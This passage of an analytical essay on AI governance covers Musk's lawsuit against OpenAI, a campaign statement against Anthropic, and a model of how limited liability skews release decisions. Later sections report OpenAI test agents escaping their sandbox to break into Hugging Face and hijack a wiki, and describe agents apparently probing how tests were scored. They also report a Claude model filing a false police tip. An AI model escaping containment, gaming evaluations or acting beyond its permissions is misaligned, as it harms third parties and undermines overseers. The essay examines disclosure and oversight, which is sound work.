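- the attorney general, or someone the attorney general authorises.

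An ordinary ChatGPT user is none of these, and California's attorney general declined to join the case that Elon Musk brought in 2024.

Musk sued as a donor who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He claimed that his exchanges with Sam Altman and Greg Brockman at the time had turned the gifts into a charitable trust, which the two men then breached by building a commercial company and enriching themselves. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that Musk wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure unwound. He also wanted Altman removed from the board. According to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), OpenAI responded that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was trying to undercut a rival to his own company,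 xAI.

The trial was decided on whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue over the alleged breach of trust and filed on August 5, 2024, so he would lose if that period had begun before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. Musk replied that the breach wasn't complete, or that he wasn't aware of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the limits on investors' profits. On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims.

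Daily Journal reports that the jurors answered only the first question on the verdict form, so they didn't decide whether the early promises had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had breached it. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the company to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, who had co-written the 2021 reply to Bebchuk and Tallarita on stakeholder governance, said the verdict was "substantive" because Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor. That may well be right about Musk, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI kept its promises.

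Molo plans to appeal, but the judge said there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding, and appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Even a successful appeal would probably just send the case back to trial.

Musk was an awkward proxy for the public because, although the money would have gone to charity if he had won, xAI would have gained from the disruption of OpenAI. That wouldn't be a reason to dismiss a good claim, since few people without a private motive would pay for a lawsuit this size. The time limit is a more general problem, because outsiders usually learn of a charity's decisions late, and a donor who waits to see how a restructuring turns out may lose the right to challenge it. California's attorney general has ten years to bring such claims. For now, enforcing OpenAI's mission is mostly up to that office and its counterpart in Delaware, which negotiated the conditions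 on the 2025 restructuring.

### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

Campaign groups can object publicly without a judge's permission. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

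The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signatories a rare coalition, and they are an unusual mix. They include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the head of the Authors Guild and a former prime minister of Nepal. Oliver Hart, one of the two economists behind the theory of amoral drift, also signed, as did Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, count more than 1,000 signatories by November 24.

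The range of signatories got attention, but it also limited what the statement could demand. People who want AI development to stop and people who want it to speed up can agree that Anthropic's branding is misleading, but they would struggle to agree on what the company should do next. The statement asks readers to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to amass power but sets no condition that the company could meet, such as delaying a particular model. Some signatories run AI companies, so they may have commercial reasons for disliking Anthropic.

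Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out the organisers' three charges. The first is that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning everyone else about it. The company's defence is that responsible developers need to be at the front. In a September essay, Dario Amodei argued that not building the technology could leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, answers that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that supposedly force the race. (So8res is the pen name of Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the statement.)

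The organisers also say that in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, by dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally. This is the most damaging charge, because keeping those commitments would have required more sacrifice from Anthropic than any other part of the policy.

The evidence is more mixed on the last charge, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses the company's leaked draft of a federal bill, which was stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. It would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than nothing. But Anthropic had publicly endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025. Mowshowitz also thinks a company can be the best of the available developers and still not good enough, which is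 probably the fairest reading of "not a safe AI company".

Amodei in effect replied the next day at the Nasdaq, though his remarks quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) don't mention the statement. He promised to pace the training and release of models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe, and said the company would not bend to business or political pressure. This is a strong promise that critics can quote if Anthropic breaks it. But the company itself will judge how long is necessary, and nine months earlier it had removed a written commitment much like this one.

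The statement had no visible effect on the share offering. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from it and another $26 billion in a private sale, and the shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price. There is little reason to think they would have risen further without the statement, since investors had already read in the prospectus that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the filing also warned of a backlash over the company's views on safety. The charge that Anthropic is racing to build the most powerful technology in the world may even have appealed to some buyers.

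The signatories would have more leverage over the people Anthropic wants to hire. Many of its researchers joined because they believed it was the careful developer. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. If good candidates turned down offers or several senior researchers resigned for the reasons in the statement, Anthropic would have to take the charge more seriously than its shareholders did.

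## Types of conflict, and the dispute over the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in

Most conflicts between a developer's stakeholders are about who gets the gains, who bears the risk, when something should happen, or who gets to know what.

Conflicts over gains are the easiest to settle, because the parties can split the money. When Microsoft and OpenAI disagreed about revenue, they could bargain over a percentage and a cap. Conflicts over risk are harder to settle, partly because the people who might get hurt rarely take part in the negotiations, and partly because people who are killed can't be compensated. Conflicts over timing usually have to be settled with one decision for everyone. A developer can't release the same model in March for employees with shares to sell and in June for people who want more testing, though it can start with a small group of customers.

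Conflicts over information often decide the other conflicts, since people can't object to a risk they have never heard of. A careful company has a good reason to delay publishing, because it can release information later but can't take it back once it is public. A company with something to hide can use the same reason as an excuse.

The entries in the table are judgments about the usual case, and a particular decision could easily change them.

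| Pair | Main conflict | Main shared interest |
|---|---|---|
| Employees and investors | Gains: new shares for staff dilute investors | A rising share price |
| Employees and partner platforms | Gains: money spent on chips can't go on pay | Enough computing power for the next model |
| Employees and governments | Information: what staff may tell officials | Safety rules that bind every developer |
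| Employees and the public | Timing: staff with a share sale ahead may want an early release | Avoiding a disaster that would hurt both |
| Investors and partner platforms | Gains: rent for chips comes out of profit | A developer that can pay its bills |
| Investors and governments | Timing: compulsory tests postpone revenue | Predictable rules |
| Investors and the public | Risk: investors can lose only what they put in | Products that people want to use |
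| Partner platforms and governments | Information: what a cloud company must reveal about its customers | Secure data centres |
| Partner platforms and the public | Risk: residents may pay for power lines that a failed developer no longer needs | Reliable electricity |
| Governments and the public | Information: officials keep some uses of AI secret | Preventing a catastrophe |

### A gamble that pays only the owners

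Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a model early. The release has a 99% chance of earning it $20 billion and a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, of which the company can pay at most $1 trillion.

| | Goes well (0.99) | Goes badly (0.01) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | +$20 billion | −$1,000 billion | +$9.8 billion |
| Society, including the owners | +$20 billion | −$5,000 billion | −$30.2 billion |

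The owners come out ahead on average, so they release the model. The two results differ by $40 billion, which is the expected harm from a 1% chance of $4,000 billion in damage that nobody would pay for. The owners would refuse to release the model if the chance of disaster were above about 2%, but society would want them to refuse above about 0.4%. Between those two figures, rational owners will take a risk that is bad for everyone else.

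The $1,000 billion ceiling is high. Anthropic's shares are worth more than that, but most of their value is expected future profit, which would disappear after a disaster on this scale. If the ceiling were instead the company's cash after its listing, perhaps $250 billion, the owners' expected gain would rise to $17.3 billion.

One objection is that the example counts only what the company earns, while users often get more from a product than they pay for it. If the early release were worth another $31 billion to users, society would come out slightly ahead. That isn't impossible, but the $31 billion would have to come entirely from users getting those benefits a few months sooner.

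The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this kind of case in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). An injurer treats any harm greater than its assets as if it equalled those assets, so it takes too little care and does risky things too often. Suppose three more months of testing would cut the chance of disaster to 0.001 but halve the company's earnings to $10 billion. The owners' expected gain would fall from $9.8 billion to about $9.0 billion, so they would skip the tests. Society's expected result would improve by about $35 billion if they ran them.

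Liability makes a company take harm into account, but only up to what it can pay. In the example, the owners would give up the early release only if a court could collect at least $1,980 billion, about twice what the company has, so raising the damages would not change their decision. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts award punitive damages when a model does a small amount of harm that could easily have been enormous. These damages would reflect the larger risk, and the company could still afford to pay them.

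With insurance, a company pays before the disaster. A fair premium for full cover would be $50 billion, far more than the release could earn, so a company that had to buy it would delay the release. But a company that can't pay for the whole harm has little reason to buy full cover voluntarily, because most of the benefit would go to its victims. The world's reinsurers probably couldn't pay $5,000 billion either. If an insurer can't tell how carefully a company tests its models, it will charge careful and careless companies the same, which weakens the incentive to be careful.

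Regulation can require the tests even if the company could pay little afterwards, but the regulator has to know the risk. If officials put the chance of disaster at 0.1%, they would approve the early release, because at that risk society would expect to gain about $15 billion. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that regulation works better where injurers can't pay or may escape a lawsuit, and liability works better where they know more about the risk than officials do. Frontier developers often can't pay and usually know more, so regulating them well depends on getting them to share what they know, even though they have a financial reason not to.

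### Who knew about the break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody seems to have been hurt. Most of the dispute since then has been about what OpenAI knew and whom it told.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI teams see agents misbehaving and raise no alarm |
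| July 11–13 | The agents attack Hugging Face, which contains the intrusion |
| July 16 | Hugging Face tells the public |
| July 18–19 | OpenAI finds evidence in its own logs |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports |
| Around October 1 | OpenAI says it has alerted more than 100 organisations to misbehaving agents |
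| November 16 | California sues |

OpenAI's staff had the first hints. The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* dates the first missed alarm to late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several later signs that the company missed or did not act on. The account of the July log search comes from a timeline by the security firm Rescana, which is weaker evidence than the companies' own statements.

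There are two accounts of how OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and in both, Hugging Face understood the attack first. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, relies on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August. In that account, OpenAI had already investigated internally when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, and then discovered that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Both accounts could be true if the internal investigation had found only part of what had happened.

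Even accurate statements could mislead. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, while Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI was presumably talking about its own customers, but someone who read only its statement could easily have concluded that the agents had not reached anyone's data.

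OpenAI's tests caused the break-in, which also complicates the common assumption that a developer reduces risk by testing a model for longer before releasing it. OpenAI mainly blamed an internal research model that no customer could use. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says in a heading that its production guardrails "would have detected" the incident as unsafe. OpenAI was therefore giving paying customers a protection that it hadn't given outsiders whose computers its experiments might reach. Testers can have good reasons to switch off safeguards, since otherwise they may measure the safeguards and not the model, but a monitor that only watches and alerts people wouldn't have spoiled the results.

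In early August, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Later that month, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Other AI executives had pressed for details in July, though Fortune (2026) reports that Greg Brockman dodged journalists' questions because OpenAI was still investigating.

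Investors and cloud partners said much less in public. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, put the cost to OpenAI in the millions of dollars, which the company could easily absorb. Large backers may have asked hard questions privately, but they had little financial reason to demand a change. As in the worked example, the harm had fallen mostly on others.

OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki site, and the company reportedly knew for months but said nothing until independent researchers revealed it, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents.

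### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to study how OpenAI's agents had behaved. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the terms of the investigation.

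OpenAI chose the period METR could examine, June 26 to July 13. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and how OpenAI ran its internal investigation. METR therefore could not say why nobody had raised the alarm in May, which is arguably the most important question for outsiders. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. METR's private report to the company included more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, let METR publish only thirty. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

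Even so, the investigation was valuable. The original plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, first to answer questions about the data and then to fill gaps they had noted. It also gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. In the investigators' view, the agents mostly wanted to learn how a test was scored, whereas Hugging Face had thought they wanted the answers. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

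The investigators acknowledged in a footnote that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive claims. They deserve great credit for disclosing this pressure, but any investigator who needs the company's permission to return will face it. In Emerson's terms, METR depends on OpenAI for something it can't get elsewhere.

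### The October dismissals

On October 1, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact.

OpenAI says it found a pattern of misconduct and that the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, but it hasn't published the details. It told reporters that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, OpenAI had a real security reason to be strict, especially so soon after its own agents had broken into its systems.

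The three replied on October 8 with a four-page letter and separate posts. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, sets out what each of them said:

- Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.
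- Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping advanced models possible to monitor. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything, and he believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

They also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information and worried that the company would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

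Neither side has published enough to settle the matter. The timing and the people involved make the researchers' suspicion reasonable, but two of the three describe quite different accusations, and an investigation into email access may have nothing to do with METR. Employers usually keep such reasons private to protect the employee. That argument is weaker here because all three have discussed their cases publicly, though OpenAI may also be thinking of future lawsuits. OpenAI could reduce the damage by telling its remaining staff exactly which kinds of sharing it forbids. Employees who don't know the rules will probably avoid sharing even what is allowed, including in conversations that OpenAI wants them to have.

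The law is unlikely to help the three much. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI wrote, in a post that Nolan quotes, that California protects employees who report concerns to the government or internally, but not those who take them to private outsiders or the press. Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect private disclosures. He has a point, because otherwise any employee could give a company's security plans to an outside group and claim whistleblower protection. But the rule is odd in METR's case, because METR may know more about misbehaving agents than most officials do, yet the law treats a disclosure to it much like one to any other private outsider.

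The dismissals will look worse if OpenAI now cuts METR's access, and better if METR returns on the same or broader terms and the replacements for Korbak and Balesni can speak to it freely.

### California's lawsuit and the Commission's plans

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for misleading the public about its safeguards and for creating a public nuisance. The state says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from a company's unsafe experiments, which is essentially a legal objection to the $40 billion gap.

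California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The two counts may use different definitions, and many of the undisclosed cases may have been trivial, but OpenAI could have said so without helping attackers.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the state says the company answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has tested these claims.

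OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out one company over a challenge that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. His complaint about being singled out has some support, because METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major developers. It is a fair objection to Bonta's choice of defendant, but it does little to answer the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

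The size of the penalties depends on how the court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person misled, which could mean billions for a company with millions of customers in the state. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, and is asking for binding orders to change them. Those orders probably matter most because, like regulation, they would apply before the next accident.

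The second defendant is the OpenAI Foundation. Its safety committee can halt a release, but that power was of little use here because OpenAI hadn't released the model. The government's complaint also quotes as evidence a public warning by current and former employees that AI could soon escape human control.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. But *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the strongest regulator of released models may have no authority over the experiments that caused this break-in.

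### Anthropic's late report and its redactions

Anthropic has also had disclosure problems. In July 2026, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic did not make such incidents public until October 9, when it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on several real websites during tests and internal use. It called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The police had marked the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

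It matters how much of the delay came before Anthropic noticed what its model had done, because any delay after that was a choice rather than a monitoring problem. Silence would not have protected anyone in either case, since a private message telling the police to ignore the tip would have given nothing to hackers or competitors. If a detective had taken the tip seriously, an innocent person might have come under suspicion.

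The second case is much harder. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

That could be a good safety reason. If competitors learned from the evidence which ways of using AI in research work best, they might copy them, and everyone would have less time to make the resulting models safe. But those competitors would also take customers from Anthropic, so a company that cared only about profit would probably have redacted the same passages, and readers can infer almost nothing about Anthropic's motive from the redactions. It is somewhat reassuring that METR could still publish its overall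 estimate and its criticism that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, because a company using redactions to avoid embarrassment would have removed that criticism first.

### When secrecy serves safety

Computer security has a useful custom for cases like these. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker immediately but waits to publish the details, often for 90 days, so that the maker has time to fix it. The secrecy covers the method of attack and has an end date.

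By that standard, OpenAI was right to withhold details that would have let someone repeat the attack before Hugging Face had secured its systems. Its silence about the German wiki is much harder to defend, because the site's operators were the people who most needed to know. Disclosing the total number of incidents wouldn't help an attacker. OpenAI said it limited the excerpts from the agents' reasoning to protect its intellectual property, which may be a legitimate commercial interest but isn't a safety argument.

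Anthropic's redactions fit the custom less well, because there is no repair to wait for. Evidence about speeding up AI research might stay dangerous until competitors discover the same methods. Anthropic could at least set a date for reviewing the redactions and give officials the full text in the meantime.

### Who could check

Each group that might check a developer's reasons for secrecy has only some of the relevant information. Employees see the most, but since October they have had more reason to worry about whom they talk to. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's review of the break-in, but many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Victims and independent researchers need nobody's permission, and they uncovered both the Hugging Face intrusion and the wiki incident, but they can detect only what gets out of the developer's network.

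Invited investigators such as METR get much deeper access, within limits that the company sets. Anthropic said in September that it would let outside evaluators verify its safety practices, which would help if they could also choose what to examine. A state can subpoena information without the company's consent. California obtained the figure of more than 80 incidents, which no voluntary report had included. But the state's lawyers are now trying to win a case, so OpenAI has a strong reason to tell them as little as it can.

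METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder. Aviation has a stronger system, in which the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes whether or not the airline agrees, and the law keeps its conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages. An AI equivalent could read Anthropic's redacted evidence, look into what OpenAI's teams saw in May, and publish its findings without the dangerous details. Companies would risk less by being candid with it than with a prosecutor.

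It would still be part of a government that buys from developers and sometimes punishes them, as Anthropic found, so it would need real independence from the Pentagon and the White House. It would also need enough skilled staff, whom the developers can pay far more. METR's three investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, and left much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.
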